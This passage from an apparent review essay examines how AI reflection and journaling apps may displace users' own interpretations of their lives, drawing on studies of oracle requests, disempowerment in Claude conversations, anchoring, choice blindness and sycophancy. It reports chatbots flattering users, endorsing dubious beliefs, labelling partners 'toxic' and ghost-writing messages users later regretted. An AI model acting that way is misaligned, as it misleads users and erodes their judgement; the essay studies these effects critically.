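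This standard is practical because a researcher can apply it without knowing anything about the woman's real feelings. But it leaves out much of what happens in a journal. Cheng and colleagues exclude self-disclosure, such as "I am feeling sad", and the use of a chatbot as a journal, because they can't tell from the message alone whether the person wants advice. This is a sensible precaution against overcounting, but it means that the woman's two sentences would be labelled "not applicable" and the explanation she never asked for would not be counted.

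The team's second set of labels classifies the AI's replies and suits journaling apps better. A reply is oracular if it directly supplies an interpretation, decision or script. "You resent caring for your mother" is oracular whether or not the user asked for it. The annotators agreed slightly more on these labels, with a kappa of 0.72.

The wording of a request is also weak evidence of how much judgement someone has given up. One person may ask "Why did I snap at my sister?" to get an answer to argue with, while another asks for common reasons and adopts the first on the list. The labels also don't distinguish between high and low stakes. A text saying someone can't make it to dinner and a letter ending a marriage are both ghost-writing if the AI decides what to say. Cheng and colleagues accept these limits and don't judge which questions it is reasonable to outsource. Oracle requests are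 common, and people tend to underestimate how many they make, but neither finding shows that they make too many.

### Whether her beliefs, values and actions are her own

A more demanding standard concerns the state in which a conversation leaves the person. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with those values. A conversation disempowers her if it moves her in any of these directions. The study was led from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude.

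Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might not mislead him about the facts but pressure him, without his noticing, into believing that economic needs should come first. Or he might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express his position. The equivalents for the woman would be falsely believing that her sister never offered to drive, judging her sister selfish by a standard she doesn't hold herself, and sending a cold text message that she would never have written.

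Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person has to discover her own. An AI that substitutes its judgement for hers therefore risks disempowering her, even if the substitution is meant to help. This argument is close to the one about interpretive authority, but it allows her to rely heavily on others. Children defer to their parents, and some adults willingly let another person take charge. Such deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that go against the person's values.

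Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost anything she needs to live by her values. Losing a skill is disempowering only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, sense what matters to her or act on it. Interpreting her own feelings seems to be such a skill, so an app that left her worse at it could disempower her.

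But chat transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how a patient understands her own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment even when the doctor behaves impeccably. Reality distortion potential is present when the AI could distort the user's beliefs, for example by endorsing a dubious one. Value judgement distortion potential is present when the user delegates moral judgements, and action distortion potential is present when she largely delegates actions that involve her values. The last two are defined by delegation, so applying this authenticity-based standard to transcripts is quite similar to asking what the person delegated.

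The study covered about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe".

| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
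| Severe value judgement or action distortion potential | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Moderate or severe potential of any form, in relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in software development | Below 1% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken a distorted action | 0.018% |

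Severe cases are rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but that would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. The high rate for relationships matters more for guided reflection, where people bring problems such as a quarrel with a sister. Reality distortion potential came most often from sycophantic agreement, and most often concerned another person's state of mind. In other conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they received and rarely pushed back.

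The clearest evidence of real harm is regret. In around 50 cases, users had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude drafted or coached, and many came back unhappy, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users were applying their own standard, so nobody else had to decide what their values were. But regret shows up only when people notice the harm and report it in the same conversation. Most users who had come to believe something false still believed it. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, but they rightly don't conclude that there was none, since a person whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret. They regard their figures for actual disempowerment as lower bounds.

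The 8% figure does not measure harm, because it includes people who repeatedly asked "What should I do?" and may have received good advice that suited them. The ratings are also approximate. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can change whether a conversation counts towards the 8%, because the cutoff falls between "mild" and "moderate". The study considered each conversation separately, so it could not show whether someone consulted friends before acting on the advice. It also covers only Claude, and other models may behave differently with the same users.

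The problem may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the increase took several months, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, if better models gave users fewer plain failures to complain about, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the rated sample.

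### What she would endorse on reflection

The woman could also judge her own reliance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If that person had said they wanted to become a better programmer, writing the code for them could be a disservice.

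This standard can distinguish between two people who make the same request. Both ask their app why they snapped, but one wants to stop thinking about it and go to sleep, while the other took up journaling to understand herself better. Both requests count as "interpreter" in Cheng and colleagues' typology, but only the second user has a reason to object if the app does all the interpreting. Endorsement also allows for people whose wishes change from day to day. One participant in the study said they tend to ask AI to decide when they are stressed or facing big decisions, but like to work things out for themselves once life is back to normal.

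In that study, 52 people donated their chat histories and saw an analysis of how they used AI. Afterwards, 25 said they used it about the right amount, 23 said more than they would like and 4 said less. Asked how AI should respond to subjective personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help and 6 towards being told. These are the considered views of a small group of regular users. The analysis may have influenced them, since it gave their oracle requests the unflattering description "Tell me what to think or do", but most still did not want AI to withhold its opinions.

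People's immediate and reflective preferences may also differ. Cheng and colleagues had 198 crowdworkers compare ordinary oracular replies with replies from models that they had trained to be less oracular. The crowdworkers preferred the oracular replies when asked about their immediate preference, and the less oracular ones when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation". But the second question supplied the goal, so this result doesn't show that people would prefer the less oracular replies on reflection.

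A harder problem is that the interpretation may affect the reflection. If believing the app has led the woman to look for unfairness in every trip to the clinic, she will probably say a month later that she is glad it told her about her resentment. Her endorsement then depends on the interpretation it is supposed to assess. It would be more convincing if she had said beforehand, on a calm day, what she wanted from the app, and later reread the original entry alongside two or three other explanations of the phone call. That would give her something to compare with the app's interpretation, though it would not restore the view she would have had without the app.

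### The consent argument

Some people would say this worry is misplaced, because adults may delegate what they like in their own lives, and these users choose to ask and seem pleased with what they get. In the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three forms.

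The argument deserves more respect than it usually gets. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. One of Cheng and colleagues' donors wondered whether they were giving away their autonomy to ChatGPT, then explained that they get "decision overwhelm" and want something else to take care of it. It isn't obvious that anyone should stop them. Refusing to help also has drawbacks. Anthropic's constitution counts unhelpfulness as a real risk and paternalism as a form of disrespect, and an app that answers a direct question with "What do *you* think?" could easily be both unhelpful and paternalistic.

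The ratings are the weakest part of the argument. They apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that helped them think. They also don't identify users who have been misled. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but rated those with signs of distorted judgements or actions well below average. The low ratings are partly to be expected, because regret was often one of the signs used to identify those conversations. The high ratings are more troubling, since they mean that users can be pleased with a conversation because it misled them.

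A defender could reply that false beliefs are a special case, but this only partly covers the woman's phone call. If the AI tells a man that his neighbours are spying on him, it can be factually wrong, whereas the meaning of a phone call depends partly on the person who made it. That is true of the woman's view of how she and her sister share the driving, but the AI can still be wrong about why she snapped or what her sister was thinking.

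Consent also normally requires some idea of what one is agreeing to, and many people don't know how often they ask AI to judge or decide for them. They don't need complete knowledge, since few patients understand an operation as well as their surgeon does. But medicine doesn't treat a patient's satisfaction as proof of good treatment, and it trains doctors in ethics and expects them to act in the patient's interests. The user of a journal app may have little assurance of that kind, and the company that makes the app usually benefits if she keeps using it.

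Even informed consent would not cover the woman's case, because she never asked why she had snapped. Choosing an app that interprets entries implies some consent, and it would imply more if the app had clearly explained what it does and let her turn the feature off. But agreeing to receive insights in general is very different from agreeing to be told, late in the evening, that she resents her mother's care.

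She also can't consent for other people. Her sister has no say in whether the app describes her as selfish, but will be affected if the woman believes it. The woman's satisfaction therefore can't show that the conversation did no harm. This doesn't mean people need their relatives' permission to complain about them, and friends take sides too.

Her rating may also affect other users, because training on ratings could lead the next version to offer more verdicts and scripts to people who wanted something else. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in a standard preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the scores for such training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and had the model pick the best. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the full set.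 This is partly reassuring, because users seemed to prefer such replies and the model did not favor them. But it did not penalize them either, so training on its scores would do little to make a chatbot produce fewer of them.

The consent argument is strongest when the person asked for the interpretation, knew roughly what she was getting, and would still be content with it a month later. If the question also concerned only a passing mood, there seems little to object to on her behalf. An app that interprets every entry as soon as she writes it does not check whether any of these conditions is met.

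## How a supplied interpretation displaces a person's own

An app's interpretation displaces a user's own if it replaces one they would otherwise have formed, or changes theirs without their noticing. Nobody can observe what the user would otherwise have thought, so experimenters randomly assign people to receive different feedback and compare what people in each group then say about themselves.

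Many of these experiments predate language models and concern simpler judgments than how to interpret a quarrel, such as how funny a joke is. They are still relevant because neither judgment has a correct answer. But people may hold an account of their own life more firmly than an opinion about a joke, so it matters how closely each experiment resembles what a journaling app does.

### Displayed ratings shift people's own

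Recommender systems, which suggest films and products, predict how much a user will like something and often display the prediction. The prediction can act as an anchor, pulling people's own estimates towards it. Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. When people saw a prediction set one point above or below that rating, their new ratings moved in the same direction.

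These people were recalling films, so the number may only have filled a gap in memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ruled this out in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) by having 206 people watch an episode of a comedy they had never seen and rate it straight afterwards, from 1 to 5. Most of them first saw a rating that software had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had set it at random to either 4.5 or 1.5.

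| When viewers saw the prediction, and how the researchers described the system | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, no warning | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode, no warning | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before the episode, with a warning that the system was at an early stage and its prediction tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 |

Viewers who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22. A meaningless number therefore moved ratings by up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The effect was just as large when people saw the number after the episode, when it could no longer affect how they experienced the jokes. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably happens while people are working out their answer. If the woman's anger rating rises from 3 to 5 after the app suggests 7, this result makes it a little more likely that she deferred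 to the app or used the scale differently, and less likely that she became angrier.

The warning shrank the gap to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. So people gave the number weight because they thought the software had some basis for it, not just because they saw it. An app that labels its interpretations as guesses should therefore have less influence than one that doesn't.

In another of the team's experiments, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points. On average, ratings drifted by 0.35 points for every point of shift, slightly more than the weight people usually give to advice. But individuals varied enormously. The correlation between the shift and a person's drift ranged from 0.87 down to −0.27, so a few people tended to move away from the number. A fuller account of this work appeared in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems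 Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

Anchoring therefore affects reports of subjective experience, such as how much someone enjoyed a joke. But none of these participants received an explanation of why they had laughed, so it is an inference that anchoring also affects how people interpret their lives. The inference is strongest for apps that attach numbers to feelings. Mindsera's "25% stress and 75% frustration" is falsely precise, since a journal entry can't show that the writer's frustration was 75% rather than 60%. The figures look like measurements, which may give them the authority that the warning removed in the comedy experiment. A direct test would have to compare the percentages with plain words such as "mostly frustrated".

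### Being told how one feels

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that came closer to what a reflection tool does. A sensor measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from excitement, fear or effort. Each of the 64 participants saw their readings presented as a measure of how "alert and engaged" they were, as a measure of how "stressed" they were, or without any emotional meaning.

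The framing significantly changed what people said they were feeling. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions. That belief may be common. In the same researchers' survey of 188 people, many expected automatic tracking to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

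This experiment does show an effect on how people interpret their own experience, at least for a passing emotion. Skin conductance suits the experiment because arousal can accompany either stress or interest, so participants had little evidence against the label. If Taylor is right that a new description can change a feeling, some of those who saw "stressed" may have become more stressed, and the experiment can't distinguish this from deference to the label. Accepting a claim about one's motives is also a much bigger step than accepting one about one's mood. Someone could believe a sensor reading that she is tense and still reject one that she resents her mother's care.

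### Accepting a false account of oneself

People can also fail to notice when somebody swaps their stated opinion for its opposite, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 volunteers a paper survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. A trick with glue and a hidden layer of paper reversed the meaning of two statements before the volunteers turned back to them. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that they should.

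The researchers then asked the volunteers to read out their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of them missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before. They saw an answer in their own handwriting and looked in good faith for reasons to support it. Most people can find such reasons for either side of a contested question.

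A user knows that she didn't write a journaling app's reply, but she could more easily mistake co-written text for her own. If the woman accepts the suggestion "because she leaves everything to me" with one keypress and rereads the entry in the spring, she may take it for her own explanation and defend it. Kvietkute points to research in which people claimed authorship of AI-generated text despite feeling little ownership of it, and adds that people who save such text may later encounter it as an earlier account of themselves. However, the choice blindness survey concerned moral opinions and relied on deception, so applying its finding to AI interpretations is only an inference.

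People also accept descriptions that would suit almost anyone. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, gave them all the same profile, presented as individual results. He had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students rated how well the profile captured their personality from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. This shows that a feeling of recognition is poor evidence of insight, so when an app asks users whether an interpretation "resonates", a yes is poor evidence too. The demonstration doesn't show displacement, because the students could have rated the profile highly without changing how they saw themselves.

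*Dice in the Black Box* (2018) reports a similar result with software. Twelve people wrote about their feelings while an "E-meter" appeared to judge how positive or negative the writing was. The readings were random, yet the median user rated the meter 5 out of 7, or slightly accurate. Many tested it as they wrote. When a reading didn't match their mood, users often made excuses for the meter, and one decided that it was rating the text rather than their mood. Twelve users are far too few to show how common this is. The woman could protect the app's explanation in the same way, by supposing that if she can't find any resentment towards her mother, it must be deep down.

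### Committing to one reading

Forer's sentences worked because they were vague. Language models tend to make the opposite mistake, giving one definite account where the evidence allows several. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 questions about ambiguous situations in dating, teaching, work and friendship. In one, a supervisor has been unusually cold in two meetings, although nothing explicit has happened. The researchers put each question once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025.

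Only 9 of the 72 replies kept the uncertainty open. In 29, the model gave a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. This account sometimes extended the user's suspicion and sometimes replaced it with an equally confident alternative. For example, when a student feared that a teacher thought poorly of them, Claude told the student they were "probably reading too much into it", then explained what might really be going on. Words such as "maybe" didn't help much, since in 63 replies the model hedged but still organised its answer around one explanation.

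The models built on the user's suspicion in 36% of replies when the question was in the first person, compared with 19% when it described the same kind of situation from outside. They overturned the suspicion in 8% of replies to first-person questions, compared with 17% for the others.

The headline figure probably overstates how often the replies failed to preserve uncertainty. To count as preserving it, a reply also had to avoid any advice that presupposed one reading. In one reply that failed this test, Gemini leaned towards an innocent explanation for a friend's unpaid debt and recommended a gentle conversation, though asking the friend is how anyone would find out the reason. One researcher coded the replies, with no second coder to check agreement, and the models are now old. The finding that 29 replies, or 40%, settled on a single account depends less on the strict definition.

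How a person asks also affects the response. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight other models on 604 ambiguous social episodes, first asking for a numbered list of plausible explanations. The models mostly gave neutral possibilities, and high-certainty wording was rare, at under 5%. The researchers then sent three scripted follow-ups, as a worried person might. The first two asked for a shorter interpretation and the last asked for a clearer answer, but none added facts about the episode.

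The replies became more certain and more flattering. To measure this, the researchers scored each interpretation of the user +1 if it was favourable, 0 if neutral and −1 if unfavourable. They multiplied each score by 1/3 if the model presented the interpretation as possible, 2/3 if likely and 1 if highly certain, and averaged the results. If a model tells the woman that she was probably exhausted and doing her best (+2/3), but that she may have been unfair (−1/3), the average is (2/3 − 1/3) / 2 = 1/6, or about +17%. In the experiment, the average score rose from +3.8% in the first reply to +17.7% in the fourth. When the user had mentioned symptoms of social anxiety, it rose from +5.2% to +23.4%.

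The models' replies were more certain at the end of a conversation than when the researchers sent the same final request on its own. Asking for a clearer answer would naturally produce one, but being asked again apparently also made the models more certain. Mentioning symptoms of depression raised the share of negative explanations in the first reply from 30% to 39%, although the episode was the same. A person who is already inclined to think that her sister is angry with her may therefore get more support for this from the model because she said she was feeling low.

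Neither experiment measured what users went on to believe, and both mostly concerned other people's intentions rather than the user's own feelings, so displacement is an inference from how the models behave. The risk is greatest for someone who asks about the phone call again and again. In their work on oracles, Cheng and colleagues warn that models may encourage rumination because they will analyse an unresolvable question indefinitely. If Fong and colleagues' result holds for real conversations, the user will also find the answers more and more convincing just because she kept asking.

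### Agreement that makes people more certain

The best evidence that language models change how people interpret their own lives comes from experiments on sycophancy. Myra Cheng, who also co-led the oracle study, ran three of these with a different team. In the most realistic one, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people in the United States recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a chatbot that endorsed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models did or one that did not.

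Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 25%. They also rated their willingness to apologise, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behaviour 0.49 points lower, a fall of about 10%. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible reason, which is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to bring up how they might see things.

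In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.55 and 2.07 points on the "in the right" scale. People may hold their views about a real quarrel more firmly because they know things about it that they haven't told the chatbot. The imagined conflicts also left more room for a flattering reply to mislead, because most readers of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

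The effect was about as strong whether the reply had a warm, human tone or a machine-like one. It was also about as strong when people believed the reply came from a human as when they knew it came from AI, so a "written by AI" label would probably not protect users. People who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more, which is awkward for journaling apps because people are drawn to them partly for a neutral outside view.

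In these experiments the chatbot usually endorsed the interpretation people arrived with rather than giving them a new one. That may have displaced the woman's next interpretation, in which she would have started to wonder how the call sounded to her sister. This is harder for her to notice than an unfamiliar explanation, because the conclusion is mostly her own and feels that way.

The experiments can't show how much of the difference is due to flattery, since talking to a chatbot that withholds approval could itself make people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by adding a neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the chat, and someone who doesn't feel like apologising then may do so a few hours later. But the participants were interpreting events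 from their own lives, and random assignment means that the chatbot's behaviour caused the difference. This mechanism has the firmest evidence of all. The effect also seems to extend beyond personal conflict. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

### Taking up the model's words

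A person may also start to describe her life in the model's vocabulary. *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models* (Fan and Liu, 2025) followed 16 adults in China with mild to moderate distress who talked to Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks. The share of words in users' messages that overlapped with the chatbot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. The average number of references to the chatbot's earlier statements rose from 1.2 to 3.3. Some users began to call their difficulties "manageable steps", and a conflict at work was redescribed as an opportunity to practise assertiveness.

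On Taylor's view, such changes matter because new words can alter the feeling they describe. Someone who comes to see a conflict at work as practice in assertiveness may no longer see it as something to be angry about. That could be a relief, or it could hide a legitimate grievance against an employer. The users mostly described it as a relief. Their scores on a scale of meaning-making rose from 23.8 to 28.4, and several reported feeling more hopeful.

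This study concerns people's interpretations of their own lives, but it can't show that the chatbot's vocabulary displaced theirs because it had no comparison group. Two parties who discuss the same job for a month will share more words by the end, and friends also pick up each other's phrases. Users who found the chatbot more empathic adopted more of its language, but with only 16 people, that correlation (*r* = 0.44) could well be due to chance. A better test would randomly assign users to chatbots that use different metaphors, then check which metaphors the users choose when they describe the same problem to a friend.

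Some of the 16 participants resisted the chatbot's framing throughout, and a few saw it only as a prompt that kept them talking. One participant said the typing itself helped, because it forced them to organise their thoughts. Expressive writing could have done the same without a chatbot's reply.

### Losing the delay

An app that replies within seconds may also leave people less time to reconsider. According to Kvietkute, the passage of time used to help people reflect on themselves without anyone planning it. Details fade, and unpleasant memories usually lose their emotional force faster than pleasant ones. Meanwhile, new experiences change how a person sees the event. If the woman had found no explanation that night, she might have thought about the phone call on Sunday, after a good night's sleep and lunch with her sister, and decided it meant little.

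A stored conversation doesn't change in this way, so the woman has to decide whether and when to go back to it, which Kvietkute calls "time work". If she leaves that decision to the app's default settings, the company that designed them decides for her, for example by resurfacing old entries or using them in new replies.

The argument about delay is plausible but conceptual, and no experiment has yet tested it on AI interpretations. Kvietkute cites research on incubation, in which time away from a problem can make it easier to solve, but those problems have solutions that people can recognise when they find them. Paper diaries also preserve old explanations, and waiting can be bad for someone who spends the time replaying the call. People feel less distressed when they imagine looking back on a recent upset from the distant future, so an app might provide some of the benefit of delay sooner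 by asking them to do this in one question.

A quick answer doesn't force anyone to stop thinking, either. The woman can read the app's explanation and discard it the next morning, but she can't go back to thinking about Sunday's phone call as if nobody had explained it. Researchers could test how much this matters by delaying the interpretation until the next day for a random half of an app's users, then comparing how the two groups explain the same events a month later.

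### When an interpretation doesn't fit

People often reject what software tells them about themselves. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) describes an experiment in which a dashboard showed participants an emotional analysis of their messages. Opinions were sharply divided, and people disregarded the feedback when the software missed the context. "I did not think I was being negative," one participant said. Cosley and colleagues found that users could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions, even when their ratings moved towards a prediction.

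*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of inaccurate smartwatch data, suggests that the difference lies in how certain people are of their feelings. Users who were certain trusted themselves over the watch. Even so, data suggesting that they were worse off than they felt sometimes worried them. Data suggesting that they were better off cheered some of them up, while a few felt that it invalidated their negative emotions. The sample was small, but the pattern fits Hollis and colleagues' experiment, in which ambiguous arousal gave people little reason to be certain. A supplied interpretation probably has the most influence on someone who hasn't yet formed their own, and the woman's two sentences contain little interpretation of her own.

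A wrong interpretation can even help. The remark about her mother might make the woman say, "No, it's that she always rings during dinner," which she might not have thought of if the app had only asked how she felt. The supplied interpretation gives her something to disagree with, and the one she ends up with is more clearly hers than it would have been otherwise. In the study that Cheng and colleagues cite, inaccurate inferences prompted as much reflection as accurate ones, and in a journaling deployment, interpretations that didn't fit helped some users find their own.

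This benefit depends on her noticing that something is wrong. She is likely to notice if the app blames the quarrel on a promotion she never wanted, but less likely to if its explanation is vague enough to fit anyone, agrees with what she already thought, or matches a sentence she accepted last month and now believes was her own. Researchers therefore can't learn much from people who correct an app's mistakes about how often other users miss them. They would have to record people's own explanations before showing them the AI's, then ask for their explanations again after enough time had passed for them to forget which were theirs.

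## Ownership of an insight: what trials of reflection tools found

Some researchers ask people right after a session how much the result feels like their own. Psychologists call this feeling "ownership". A person owns an insight if she regards it as her own view of her life, and not just as something the software told her.

People easily confuse ownership with authorship (who produced the idea or the words), control (who decided what the text would say), and benefit (whether the person is better off). The table separates them for the woman who types "I snapped at my sister because" and accepts the app's suggestion, "she leaves everything to me."

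| | Question | Answer in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who produced the explanation? | The software |
| Control | Who decided that it went into the entry? | She did, with one keypress |
| Ownership | Does she regard it as her own view? | Perhaps, if she already half believed it |
| Benefit | Is she better off for having it? | It may help her sleep, or make the next phone call worse |

The four can also occur separately in ordinary life. A teenager whose father makes her write an apology is its author, but she may not mean it. A man who approves every line of a letter his lawyer wrote controls it, and the letter may win his case even if it sounds nothing like him.

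A high ownership score does not rule out that the AI's interpretation has replaced the user's own, because people can sincerely defend an opinion that was never theirs, as the choice blindness survey showed. A low score can be harmless, since it may mean only that the person remembers who wrote the sentence.

### Questions compared with suggested wording

The gratitude-writing experiment by Bui and colleagues tested ownership most directly. They randomly assigned 401 people to write either a letter thanking one person or a reflection on many things they were grateful for. About half used the scaffolding version, which asked questions, and the rest used the co-writing version, which offered to finish their sentences. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes and rated their well-being before and after.

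To measure ownership, the researchers asked participants, "To whom should this text belong?" Participants answered on a slider from −100 (AI) to +100 (Me). They also rated their agreement with five statements, including "I drafted this text" and "I feel like I am the author of the text."

| Outcome | Co-writing compared with scaffolding |
|---|---|
| Usability and user experience | Higher with co-writing |
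| Balance of positive over negative feelings (−24 to +24) | Rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points with co-writing; flat or down by up to 0.5 with scaffolding |
| Life satisfaction, gratitude, feeling uplifted | Rose with both, with no detectable difference |
| Ownership slider | Higher with scaffolding |
| Five ownership statements | No detectable difference |
| Sliders for who controlled the content and who took the lead | No detectable difference |

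The gap on the ownership slider was modest. The type of AI help accounted for 2% of the variation in people's answers, equivalent to a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations. The gap was largest among people writing reflections, at 22 points on the 200-point slider. It was not significant among letter writers, but the data were too weak to show that the gap really differed between the two groups.

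The two ownership measures may have produced different results because the five statements are mostly about authorship. Co-writers accepted only 12% of the suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections, so most of them could truthfully agree that they had drafted the text. On the slider, they had to divide the text between themselves and the AI, and even a few borrowed phrases could affect that division. If so, suggested wording can weaken people's sense that a text is theirs even when they are still its author.

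The result could also be due to chance. Bui and colleagues compared the two versions on eleven measures of the writing experience without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction would multiply the slider's *p*-value of 0.006 by eleven, giving 0.066, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

Co-writers who accepted a larger share of the suggestions felt less ownership. The rank correlation was −0.43 for the slider and −0.24 for the five statements. Acceptance had no detectable relationship with changes in well-being or satisfaction with the text. However, participants chose how much to accept, and those who cared little about the exercise may have both accepted more suggestions and reported less ownership.

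In written comments, 12% of people who used scaffolding volunteered that the AI had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of co-writers. Co-writers complained more often that the AI interrupted their thoughts. One had something in mind, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing." But another, who rejected most of the suggestions, said they still "spurred my thought process." A suggested sentence can work like a question if it prompts the user to write a different one.

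The experiment can't show that scaffolding preserved ownership, because it had no group without AI. People who wrote alone might have felt more ownership than either group, or gained just as much in well-being. The two versions also differed in timing and placement, since suggested wording appeared almost at once inside the text, while questions came much later in a side panel. Some people in the scaffolding group hardly encountered the AI, and 16% said it was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared. Their texts may have felt like their own because they wrote them with almost no help.

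Ownership matters less in a letter of thanks than in text that explains something painful, so the letter is also an undemanding test. If the software suggests "thank you for always being there for me," the writer probably agrees, and it makes little difference whether she would have chosen another reason.

### An inspired self or an intruder

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces a bleak thought with a more constructive one. The new version was still in the first person, so participants read the model's interpretation of their experience as though they were telling it themselves. They did not see how the model had reached it.

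After reading the new version, participants rated their negative feelings an average of 0.61 points lower on a five-point scale. Ownership fell much further, by 1.93 points, with declines for 22 of the 28. They also found the new text less true to who they currently were (−1.29) but somewhat truer to who they wanted to be (+0.61).

Benefit therefore rose while ownership fell. Some of the relief would probably have come without any AI, because participants first rated their feelings just after writing about something stressful, when people in expressive-writing trials usually feel worse. The study had no comparison group to show how much. The fall in ownership is unsurprising, since participants knew they had not written the second text. They also gave these ratings before they could edit it, so the study can't show whether editing would have restored their sense of ownership.

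In the interviews, one participant felt that "an 'inspired self'" was giving her feedback. Another read the new version aloud and heard herself affirming what she would do next. Others felt that the AI had intruded, and one asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" A participant who had described worrying right up to the last moment complained that the AI had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep." A man who couldn't visit his family because of his visa status called the advice to find ways to stay connected "empty talk."

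Several participants welcomed this kind of help in some places and objected to it in others. The woman who asked "Why are you trying to be me?" had also welcomed the AI's word "beneficial", which led her to think about what a past relationship had given her. She objected to sentences beginning with "I" that gave her tasks and solutions. Another participant was struck by how accurately the word "often" described a feeling, but would not let the AI commit them to embracing their "unique identity", which they didn't feel confident saying out loud.

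In both cases, the participant accepted a word that described an experience and rejected a sentence containing a promise. This fits Moran's account of avowal, in which a person commits herself to what she says. Someone else can describe her experience accurately but can't make a resolution for her. The woman with the journal app might similarly accept "exhausted" readily but object to "I am learning to forgive my sister."

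The use of the first person also mattered. Some participants found "I" natural and private, and one felt less judged than by the mental health professionals they had met. Another was open to suggestions from a different voice, "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me." First-person wording may therefore help people adopt a good interpretation, but it may also make a bad one more offensive.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a participant's reaction depended on how closely the new text resembled them. A close match felt like a mirror, a partial match like another self, and a poor match like advice from an outsider. Participants most easily took in the interpretations that felt like a mirror. This helps if the interpretation is sound, but people may also examine an interpretation least when it resembles what they already think. Yang and colleagues distinguish this resemblance from sycophancy,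 arguing that a sycophantic AI would endorse a person's negative thoughts. But a constructive sentence such as "I did my best" can also be flattery, which makes the distinction less secure.

### Conversation compared with a written form

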